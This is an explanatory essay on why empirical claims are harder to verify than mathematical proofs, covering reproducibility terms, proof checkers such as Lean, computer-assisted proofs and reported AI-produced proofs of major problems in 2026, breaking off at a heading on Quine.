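# Why empirical claims are harder to verify than mathematical proofs

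## Claims, proofs and evidence

A mathematical proof and an experimental report both give readers a reason to accept a claim, but readers can inspect more of that reason in a proof. Every step of a proof is on the page, so anyone with the background can check it. An experimental report describes instruments, samples and measurements that remain in the laboratory, so its reader has to rely on the description. Philosophers, statisticians and measurement specialists have each studied parts of this difference, and scientists encounter it whenever they try and fail to confirm a published result.

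An example of a mathematical claim is "the square root of 2 is irrational", which means that no fraction of whole numbers equals √2. "The white powder in this vial melts at 135 °C" is about as simple as an experimental claim gets.

### What a sceptic needs in hand

To prove that no fraction of whole numbers equals √2, suppose that one does, and write it in lowest terms as a/b, so that no whole number above 1 divides both a and b. Squaring gives a² = 2b², so a² is even. An odd number has an odd square, since (2m + 1)² = 2(2m² + 2m) + 1, so a must be even. Write a = 2k. Then 4k² = 2b², so b² = 2k², which makes b² even and hence b even too. Now 2 divides both a and b, which contradicts the assumption that a/b is in lowest terms. Therefore no fraction of whole numbers equals √2.

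To check this proof, a sceptic needs to know what "even", "odd" and "fraction" mean, and to accept ordinary arithmetic and the rule that an assumption leading to a contradiction is false. She may still doubt a step, such as the claim that every fraction has a lowest form. The written proof can then be extended to show that dividing out a common factor makes both numbers smaller, and that positive whole numbers cannot keep shrinking forever. If she doesn't trust her own checking, she can rewrite the argument for a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from the axioms and rules. She can do all of this without knowing anything about the mathematician.

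A chemist might support the claim about the powder with an equally short paragraph. He packed a little of it into a thin glass tube, warmed it slowly beside a thermometer and noted the temperature at which it melted. He did this three times with fresh powder, recorded 134.8, 135.1 and 135.2 °C, and took the average. The sceptic can check the average (135.03 °C) from his paragraph, but she can't tell from it whether the powder melts at 135 °C. For everything except the average, she needs either grounds for trusting the chemist or the means to repeat his work: the vial, a way of heating its contents, a thermometer calibrated against known temperatures, and enough practice to tell melting from softening.

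A longer report would help, but no description covers everything. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, states the usual ideal that a description should be detailed enough for other scientists "with sufficient skills and means" to follow the steps, which already places part of the check outside the text. The US National Academies' report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) points out that a single study may involve hundreds or thousands of choices, many of them barely conscious. A chemist, for example, chooses what size of flask to use, whether to shake or stir the mixture, and for how long. He may not realise that one of these choices affects the result, and so may leave it out of the methods section. If he forgets to mention that he dried the powder first, the paragraph still looks complete, whereas an attentive reader of a proof can notice that one line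 does not follow from the line before and ask for the missing step.

### Verification, reproduction and replication

A claim is a statement that someone says is true. A proof of a claim is a finite series of statements that ends with the claim. Each statement is an axiom, an established theorem, a temporary supposition (like the fraction a/b above) or a consequence of earlier statements by an accepted rule of inference. Evidence for a claim is anything that gives a reason to believe it. Under this broad definition, both a proof and the liquid in the chemist's tube are evidence.

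To verify a claim is to establish, by a procedure another person can follow, that it is correct or well supported. Laboratories also use the word more narrowly. The entry *verification* in the terminology of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) defines it as confirmation, through objective evidence, that something meets specified requirements. The evidence may come from an inspection, an alternative calculation or a review of documents. In that sense, a technician can verify that a thermometer meets its maker's specification, but doing so does not verify any claim about a powder she tests with it.

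Reproduction means getting the reported result again from the same data and code. Replication means testing the same claim again with new data. If the sceptic averages the three readings in the chemist's notebook and gets 135.0, she has reproduced his result. If she takes fresh powder from the vial and melts it herself, she has attempted a replication.

Not everyone uses the two words this way. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, surveyed publications across many fields and found that some make no distinction, some draw it as above, and some reverse the words. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, used the reversed definitions until 2020, when it swapped them to match other disciplines, as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. The match is still imperfect because ACM distinguishes between using the same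 experimental setup and using a different one. If a second team melted fresh powder with the chemist's own apparatus and procedure, ACM would say that the team had reproduced his result. The Center for Open Science, which campaigns for open research practices, acknowledges in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that it ran "Reproducibility projects" that collected new data.

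The terms here follow the definitions of a National Academies committee, which distinguished reproducibility from replicability by whether a study obtains its own data. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same input data with the same computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. Anyone can do the second study, so the chemist could replicate his own measurement next week at the same bench. The committee calls a finding generalizable if it also holds in contexts or populations unlike the original ones.

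The National Academies expect a reproduction, in many cases, to agree with the original result almost to the last bit. New measurements never agree that closely, and there is more than one way to judge whether they are "consistent". Suppose two laboratories report melting points of 135.00 and 135.10 °C, each with a standard error (a measure of how far an average would vary from one set of readings to the next) of 0.01. Another two report 135 and 137 °C, each with a standard error of 1. The first pair is far closer in degrees, but its gap is about seven times the standard error of the difference, which chance would hardly ever produce. The second pair's gap is only about 1.4 times the standard error of its difference. Which pair shows the better replication depends on whether the test is closeness in degrees or how likely it is that both laboratories were measuring the same thing.

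Whether a body of research replicates can depend on the criterion for success. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Brian Nosek, Timothy Errington and many co-authors attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The rate was 49.3 per cent of papers when success meant finding a statistically significant effect (one that chance alone would rarely produce) in the original pattern. Across thirteen criteria, it ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. They also argue that no replication can be exact. If a 2009 study of political behaviour showed its participants President Obama, a replication today could show Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Choosing among these means taking a theoretical position on which features of the original study mattered. The same problem arises once the vial of powder is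 empty, because a second vial with the same label can replace it only if it holds the same substance, which is another experimental claim.

### Deductive and ampliative inference

The argument about √2 and the argument about the powder also differ in their logic. An inference is deductive when the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives this pattern: all As are Bs; this thing is an A; so this thing is a B. An inference is ampliative when its conclusion goes beyond what the premises logically contain. For example, if 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, one may infer that she speaks both. The premises make that likely, but she could belong to the other 4 per cent.

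The inference about Louise is inductive because it rests only on a frequency. Other ampliative inferences, called abductive, rest on explanation. In the encyclopedia's example, Tim and Harry have had a row that ended their friendship. Someone then sees them jogging together and concludes that they have made up, because that would best explain the sighting. The chemist uses both kinds of inference. He concludes abductively that the powder melts near 135 °C, because that best explains his readings, and he extends the result inductively from the three pinches he tested to the whole vial.

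A deductively valid argument, unlike an inference from evidence, stays valid whatever premises are added to it. An argument is deductively valid when there is no possible situation in which all its premises are true and its conclusion is false. Adding a premise can only narrow the range of situations in which all the premises hold, so it cannot introduce a counterexample. If a set of premises Γ entails a conclusion C, then Γ together with any other statements also entails C, a property logicians call monotonicity. Whatever the sceptic learns about the history of √2, or about the character of the person who showed her the proof, the conclusion still follows from the original premises.

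The conclusion of an ampliative inference holds in most of the situations that the premises allow, or in the most plausible ones, and a new premise may exclude exactly those situations. If we learn that Louise has never studied French and does not come from a French-speaking family, the figure of 96 per cent is still true, but we should no longer infer that she speaks French. If we learn that Tim and Harry are former business partners who still have money matters to settle, their jogging together no longer shows that they are friends. As *Non-monotonic inference* (2005) notes, new information may force the withdrawal of a conclusion "even though none of the original premises is retracted". The same would happen if the chemist learned that his thermometer reads three degrees too high at around 135 °C. It would still be true that he saw 134.8, 135.1 and 135.2 on the scale, but he should then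 conclude that the powder melts at about 132 °C.

Mathematicians do withdraw proofs, but they do so because someone finds a step that didn't follow or a starting point that was false. The proof was already defective when it was published. A chemist, however, may have to give up an inference that was reasonable given what he knew and contained no mistakes.

### Three questions in one word

Someone who asks whether a result has been "verified" may want to know whether the claim is true, whether the evidence supports it, or whether the researchers did the work as they describe. These questions can have different answers for the powder.

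Suppose the chemist never opened the vial, but looked up the substance named on the label in a handbook and made up three readings near the value given there. His claim may well be true, and real readings like his would have supported it, but he measured nothing. Or suppose he did the work and described it accurately, but his thermometer had drifted since passing its last check. His evidence then supports the claim by any ordinary standard, yet the claim is false. His errors could also cancel, if the thermometer reads three degrees too high and he habitually notes the temperature three degrees too early. His claim is then true, but someone who knew only about the thermometer's error would infer a lower figure from his evidence.

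For √2, settling whether the argument supports the claim also settles whether the claim is true, because valid steps from true starting points lead to a true conclusion. The mathematician's conduct hardly matters, since a proof copied from a friend, or found while trying to prove the opposite, is just as good.

Reproduction and replication test different parts of an empirical claim. When the sceptic reproduces the chemist's average, she tests whether it follows from the readings he reported. She would catch an arithmetic error, but she would get the same 135.0 from invented readings. Even this limited check often fails. The Center for Open Science reports that researchers in a large programme on the social and behavioural sciences could precisely reproduce only about half of the claims they evaluated, and about three-quarters at least approximately.

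A replication bears more directly on whether the claim is true, because it measures the powder again. It is weak evidence about the original work, since a fabricated number will replicate if the fabricator guessed right. A successful replication does not prove the claim true either. If the sceptic borrows the faulty thermometer, she will get 135 °C again, and the close agreement between the two sets of readings will look like confirmation. The National Academies note that one can judge a measurement's accuracy only against a known standard, and that tightly clustered readings may all share the same bias. Their committee also found that a rigorous, correctly analysed and openly reported study may fail to replicate, sometimes because of a source of variation that nobody had noticed. A failed replication is therefore a reason to investigate, but by itself it is poor grounds for accusing anyone.

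A proof is itself the evidence for its theorem, while a report of an experiment only describes the evidence. The rest of this report examines how far that difference holds. A reader of the paragraph about √2 has the whole reason for believing that √2 is irrational, but a reader of the chemist's paragraph has only his word that some powder melted beside a thermometer. He could add a film of the tube or a file of temperatures from an electronic sensor, which would give a sceptic more to examine. She would then also have to find out whether the powder in the film came from this vial and whether the sensor was in the right place when it recorded the temperatures.

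## How a mathematical proof is checked and what the check leaves open

The sceptic who does not trust her own reading of the √2 argument can rewrite it for a widely used proof checker such as Lean. Lean began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Formalising even a short argument takes patience, because Lean requires every step to be justified, including the obvious ones. Checking the finished proof then takes no mathematical judgement.

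### Inside a proof checker

Lean starts from rules for building expressions, rules of inference and a few axioms, and it gives every expression a type. The number 7 has the type "natural number". Less familiarly, a proof that 7 is prime has the type "7 is prime". A statement is a type, in other words, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement. Here is a complete formal proof that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold:

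```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

In the first line, p and q stand for any two statements, and h stands for a proof of p ∧ q, where ∧ means "and". The line ends with the statement to prove, q ∧ p. The second line is the proof. `And.intro` is a rule of inference that takes proofs of two statements and returns a proof of the two joined by "and".

The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks the proof. It looks up h and finds the type p ∧ q, so the right half of h is a proof of q and the left half is a proof of p. Given these in that order, `And.intro` returns an expression of type q ∧ p, which matches the first line, and the kernel accepts the theorem. If the sceptic had written `h.left` before `h.right`, the expression would have had the type p ∧ q, and the kernel would have rejected it, even though the two statements are obviously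 equivalent. The kernel checks some other steps by computation. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, it unfolds the definition of addition until both sides are the same number.

Nobody writes out a long proof at this level of detail. The sceptic can cite theorems from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, use tactics, which are programs that search for missing steps, or ask an AI model to write the whole proof. None of these sources has to be reliable, because the kernel checks the finished expression, called the proof object, wherever it came from. If the kernel is sound, a faulty tactic can waste her time but can't get a false theorem accepted.

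The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn designed Automath, one of the first systems for checking proofs by computer, in the late 1960s. The de Bruijn criterion, named after him, requires a system to produce proof objects that a simple, independent program can check. The software that finds a proof may be large and contain many faults, but the program that checks it should be short enough for a sceptic to read, or to rewrite if she distrusts the official version.

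An extreme case came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and he published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. The statement was the one already in Mathlib, which specialists had vetted. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the exported proof.

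Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files. One independent checker took about 28 minutes and another took a little over three minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). These checks did not require anyone to follow the argument. Alpöge conceded that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

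### What a reader still has to trust

Lean has three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as one, and the last lets them pick a member from any nonempty collection. Sutherland found that the Riemann proof used only these. The check matters because Lean lets a user declare any statement an axiom or use the keyword `sorry` to leave part of a proof unproved. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list shows whether the proof relies on `sorry`.

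The standard axioms could in principle contradict each other, in which case every statement would have a proof. Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians trust the axioms partly because they have worked with similar ones for a century without finding a contradiction. Like a chemist's inference from experiments, this reaches a conclusion that the evidence supports but doesn't guarantee.

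The kernel may have bugs, as earlier versions of Lean did. Programmers have therefore written kernels in several languages, reasoning that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers used on that proof have themselves been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Some program had to check those proofs too, so a reader still has to trust some code that people have checked only by reading it.

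Hardware can also fail, and a memory fault might turn a rejection into an acceptance. Lean source files can run programs while they compile, so a malicious author might tamper with the result. The communities dealt with this danger by checking an exported file that contains the proof as data and runs no code. To guard against faults in the kernel or the hardware, a sceptic can repeat the check with another program on another machine, which takes very little effort.

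Repeating the check does not help with the last item, whether the formal statement means the same as the informal theorem. The kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, not against the English sentence that statement is meant to express. Suppose the sceptic, formalising the √2 argument, defines a/b to be in lowest terms when no whole number divides both a and b, leaving out "above 1" after "whole number". Since 1 divides every whole number, no fraction meets her definition. She then states the theorem that if a/b is in lowest terms, a² is not equal to 2b². The kernel accepts a one-line proof: 1 divides both a and b, which contradicts the assumption. It would accept the same proof of the opposite conclusion, that a² is equal to 2b². Logicians call such theorems vacuous, because nothing satisfies their assumptions.

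Division can also mislead. In Lean, dividing one natural number by another rounds the quotient down, so 7/5 is 1. A proof that (a/b)² never equals 2 for natural numbers a and b therefore shows only that no whole number has the square 2, though a careless author might believe she had proved √2 irrational. The weaker result is plain from 1² = 1 and 2² = 4.

The usual defence is to have people read the statement and every definition it depends on. TauCetiProject, a Lean library, instructs its automated reviewers to look for vacuous statements and other mis-formalisations, and *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of formally stated open problems, invites outsiders to correct its entries. Another check is to use the statement. Sutherland checked whether Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements already known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, which would probably have exposed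 a defective definition. The material to read is usually far shorter than the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which a reader had to compare twelve formal statements with their informal versions instead of working through 249 pages. The reader still needs to know the subject and can make mistakes.

### Proofs written for people

Most published proofs are informal. They leave out steps that the author expects a trained reader to supply, so how well they are checked depends on who reads them and how closely. In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a flaw in it.

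Kempe knew that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. His method was to set that country aside, colour the rest of the map with four colours, and then put it back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. His argument is also correct when the country has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. Kempe followed the chain of red and blue countries leading out from the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it frees red for the missing country. If it does, it cuts the green neighbour off from the yellow one, and swapping green and yellow on the green neighbour's side frees green.

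For a country with five neighbours, Kempe used two colour swaps. Each is valid by itself, but in 1890 Percy Heawood drew a map on which making one spoils the other, leaving two bordering countries the same colour. The map showed that Kempe's argument fails, though it did not disprove the theorem, because it can be coloured with four colours in another way. Heawood needed only Kempe's paper and a pencil to find the gap, which other readers had missed for eleven years with the whole argument in front of them.

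Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to colleagues, simplifying it, generalising it and using it elsewhere. They argued that long formal derivations meant to certify computer programs could never earn the same confidence, because nobody would want to read them. Kempe's proof both supports and weakens their case, since the social process let an error stand for eleven years and then found it. The Riemann proof is harder to reconcile with their argument. Hardly anyone will read its 17 million lines of code, but the number theorist James Maynard put his confidence in it at 98 or 99 per cent within days. Their argument applies better to the statement at the top of the code. Specialists trust Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis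 because other people have read it, argued over it and built on the definitions behind it.

The geometer William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians work to increase human understanding, and that their results are reliable mainly because people think hard about the ideas, not because anyone checks formal arguments. In Alpöge's proof, understanding and formal checking are about as far apart as they can be. Maynard told The New York Times that mathematicians had "really wanted to know why it was true", and Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago agreed that a proof and an understanding of it are now different things, but he defended the release as a starting point. A theorem can be verified without being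 understood, but understanding helps with verification because a mathematician who knows why a result holds will notice when a later step or a related result does not fit with it.

### Does a computer make a theorem empirical?

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. They reduced the problem to nearly two thousand map fragments and used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that none could occur in a smallest counterexample. No one could repeat those calculations by hand.

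In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what a proof is. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could go through all of it. A crucial part of this proof was a report of what a computer had output when it ran a particular program. He regarded that output as the result of an experiment and concluded that mathematicians know the theorem partly on empirical grounds.

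Paul Teller argued in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need surveyability to find out whether they have a proof, but that it was never part of what makes something a proof. On his view, the computer gave mathematicians a new way of checking proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), agreed that computer proof has an empirical element but denied that this was new. They argued that a mathematician who relies on a long hand calculation also assumes that whoever did it followed the rules and made no slips, which is a belief about a person's behaviour.

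Both replies seem right, and they leave Tymoczko with a narrower point. "This program printed yes" is an empirical claim, and a reader may need it to believe the theorem. However, it is unusually easy to test, because anyone can copy the program exactly and run it on any suitable computer. A sceptic who wants to repeat the chemist's measurement needs his powder or something she has reason to think is the same.

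Later work also reduced how much readers have to take on trust from the computer. In 1997, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof of the four color theorem that used 633 fragments. In 2005, Georges Gonthier, with help from Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof in the proof checker Coq. It covers the reasoning about maps and proves that the programs examining the fragments are correct. Readers can therefore trust Coq's general-purpose kernel, which people also use for thousands of unrelated theorems, instead of software written for this one problem, which Appel and Haken's readers had to trust.

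In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with Samuel Ferguson, of Kepler's 1611 conjecture that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which oranges are often stacked. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computations. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain of it but could not certify all of the computer work. Hales then organised a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014 and published in 2017. The main theorem, checked in a program called HOL Light, assumes a long list of inequalities and a classification of certain graphs. The team proved the inequalities in separate runs and the classification in another checker, Isabelle. Someone therefore had to confirm that the classification assumed in HOL Light was the one proved in Isabelle, which again required understanding what the formal statements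 mean.

### A formal proof beside a written one

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof and a Lean formalisation for one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's unreleased system produced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours and that the Lean verification took another 17. Three days later, the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid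 equations*.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with Alpöge on closely related problems, asked whether OpenAI's system had drawn on their drafts. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it was public. The answer affects who gets credit, but not whether the proof is correct.

The Lean code does not certify the written paper, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They began with a toy theorem, that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid formal proof of the theorem, but the written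 argument was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found a less glaring mismatch between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. A lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of the solution to an auxiliary equation by using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the code needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. A bound on the fluid's pressure also has a different form and a different proof in the code. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code is no evidence that the paper's argument is right, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks that the code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI has said that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

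Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This limit applies to a procedure that would work for every possible text. A mathematician can still compare one lemma with one piece of code, as they did.

OpenAI announced a later result on 26 October, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside physicists checked whether the formalisation, about a million lines of Lean, matches the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied that it does. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the 1,147-page written proof was still unpublished and that the committee did not claim to understand it fully. Readers who only want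 to know whether the theorem is true don't need the written proof, provided that the physicists read the formal statement correctly. They can also check the statement themselves, because the committee published the code.

A written proof can also lack a part that readers need to check it. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can break down with no outside force. One key step depends on a file of numerical data that they did not release with the paper, though they say it will follow. Until then, nobody else can check the whole proof, and readers are in much the same position as readers of the chemist's paragraph.

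### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's largest release, published in a public repository on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts arranged in 372 groups of related results. Most of the proofs were informal, so the release tested how mathematicians cope with hundreds of such proofs at once. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and selected the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The results included claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weakened form of the Riemann Hypothesis. A valid proof remains valid even if it was selected from thousands of attempts, whereas the same selection would seriously weaken the evidence for a statistical result.

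About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to repository data cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a rougher estimate from an OpenAI representative, that about half of the results were released without full verification. OpenAI warned from the start that some of the unformalised results might have problems.

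OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts in the repository, which keeps a history of its corrections. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and a fix to one outdated citation. By late November, mathematician Melissa Lee of Monash University had reported in The Conversation that OpenAI had later corrected more manuscripts whose flaws had undermined their conclusions.

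Accounts differ on who found the sign error. According to Fakti, OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. To confirm the error, a reader needed the manuscript, the note OpenAI attached to each withdrawn paper explaining the gap, and enough of the relevant mathematics to follow the calculation as far as the wrong sign. Few people have that background, since one of the three papers concerns Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds. Those who do could confirm the error themselves, without the model, the prompts or trust in anyone's account. They could also check that the other two papers relied on the faulty construction, which is why those were withdrawn too.

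A correct formal proof could not have contained the error, because the kernel would have rejected the step. But formalising the manuscript might not have exposed the error. If the theorem were true, an AI translating the argument into Lean could have corrected the sign, as the chatbot did with the polynomial, and left the manuscript wrong.

Alex Townsend of Cornell University was not surprised that one mistake had spread through several papers, and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expected errors, some perhaps serious. He worried most about the results that had not been formalised, which were the majority. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of formalisation, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and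 only one of those had a formal proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut was overwhelmed just going through the list of abstracts, which was about 40 pages long.

Opinions of the writing varied too. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he read cited other authors better. A colleague of Lee's could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, while Michael Douglas of Harvard University saw the start of a new era. The independent advisory group that OpenAI had consulted said its involvement did not validate the results, according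 to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advised treating that claim as unverified until the company releases the model and others can repeat the work. The claim is empirical because it describes how the model behaved, and it could be false even if all 719 remaining proofs are correct.

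Only formal proofs can be checked quickly and easily by anyone with a computer, and only after somebody competent has checked that the formal statement matches the theorem. A written proof may go years without a careful enough reader, as Kempe's did, and 400 unformalised results released on one morning may go longer than most. But the errors in a complete written proof are on the page, as they are in a formal one. When Heawood published his map, nobody had to ask Kempe how he had done the work, and a geometer checking the wrong sign needed nothing from OpenAI beyond the manuscript that contained it.

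## Why observations never entail the claims they support

However much detail the chemist added to his paragraph, nobody could check his claim with only the page and a pencil, as Heawood checked Kempe's. The argument for this has four premises:

1. All the support that a proof gives its theorem is in the text of the proof.
2. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions, meaning anything besides the hypothesis that must hold for an observation to bear on it.
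3. Those assumptions are themselves empirical.
4. No report contains the evidence for all of them.

If these arguments are right, checking a report cannot settle whether its claim is true, but checking a proof can settle whether its theorem follows from the axioms.

The claim that the powder melts at 135 °C does not by itself imply anything about what the thermometer will read. To predict a reading of 135, the chemist must also assume that the thermometer is accurate near that temperature, that its bulb is as hot as the powder, that he is heating slowly enough for it to keep up, and that he can tell melting from softening. The claim and these assumptions together entail a reading of 135, so a different reading would show only that at least one of them is false. A reading of 135 would not entail that the powder melts at 135 °C, because a powder that melts at 132 °C would give the same reading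 on a thermometer that reads three degrees too high.

The chemist could close this gap on paper by adding the premise that whenever this thermometer shows 135 °C as a sample melts, the sample melts at 135 °C. His reading and this premise together entail his claim, and Lean would accept the deduction. But any doubt about the claim is now doubt about the premise, and Lean can't test a thermometer. Theorems also rest on unproved axioms, but Lean has only three standard ones, which anyone can read and which are the same for every theorem. The chemist's assumptions concern one thermometer on one afternoon, and he may not know what they all are.

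An experimenter who reports a temperature could attach the certificate from the thermometer's last check. But the certificate reports another experiment, in which a technician compared the thermometer with a better one. Relying on it means assuming that the better thermometer was accurate, that the bath kept both at the same temperature, and that nobody has dropped the instrument since. Evidence for those assumptions would come from more reports, which have assumptions of their own. At some point the experimenter will reasonably stop, because readers have no doubts left that are worth addressing, but some assumptions will still lack evidence.

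### Duhem's argument

Premise 2 comes from Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science who worked around 1900. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, from his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, Duhem compared experimental refutation with reduction to absurdity, the form of argument in the √2 proof. The physicist rejects a hypothesis when its prediction fails, much as the mathematician rejects a supposition that leads to a contradiction.

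Duhem's example was a dispute about polarised light. F. E. Neumann had proposed that its vibrations run parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener predicted that, if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45° would interfere with the incoming beam to make alternate dark and light bands. His experiment showed no such bands, so he concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that light consists of vibrations at right angles to the ray, that their average kinetic energy measures the brightness at each point, and that a photographic plate darkens more where the light is brighter. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's proposal fits the result if average potential energy measures the brightness instead.

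The √2 proof also combines its supposition with other statements, such as the fact that an odd number has an odd square. Each of those is an axiom or has its own proof, so the supposition must be the false one. Wiener's other statements were neither axioms nor proven. Duhem compared a physicist with a failed prediction to a doctor, who has to infer what is wrong from the condition of the whole patient, whereas a watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

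Duhem concluded that physics has no crucial experiments, meaning single tests that refute one theory and thereby prove its rival. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. François Arago proposed testing this and expected the result to decide between the theories. Léon Foucault then found that light travels more slowly in water. Duhem objected that this result counted against Newton's optics as a whole, including its assumptions about how water acts on the particles, and that someone could have revised the particle theory to fit. He added that even refuting the particle theory would not have proved that light consists of waves in an ether, as the rival theory held. In geometry, refuting one of two contradictory propositions proves the other, but two physical hypotheses rarely exhaust the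 possibilities. James Clerk Maxwell later proposed another hypothesis, that light is an electrical disturbance.

Duhem argued that treating an assumption as a definition exempts it from premise 3 only for as long as physicists choose to protect it. If a falling body does not accelerate steadily, for instance, a physicist can say that it was not falling freely. For thousands of years, physicists were certain that light travels in straight lines through a uniform medium, and surveyors and carpenters practically defined "straight" that way. Physicists eventually gave up the principle because they were tired of explaining away the diffraction effects that Francesco Grimaldi had observed.

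Duhem aimed the argument mainly at physics. He thought a physiologist who cuts a nerve root to see whether a limb stops moving can compare prediction and fact quite directly. But he noted that a chemist who reads a thermometer relies on the physics behind it, so the argument applies to the powder example too.

### Quine's stronger claim

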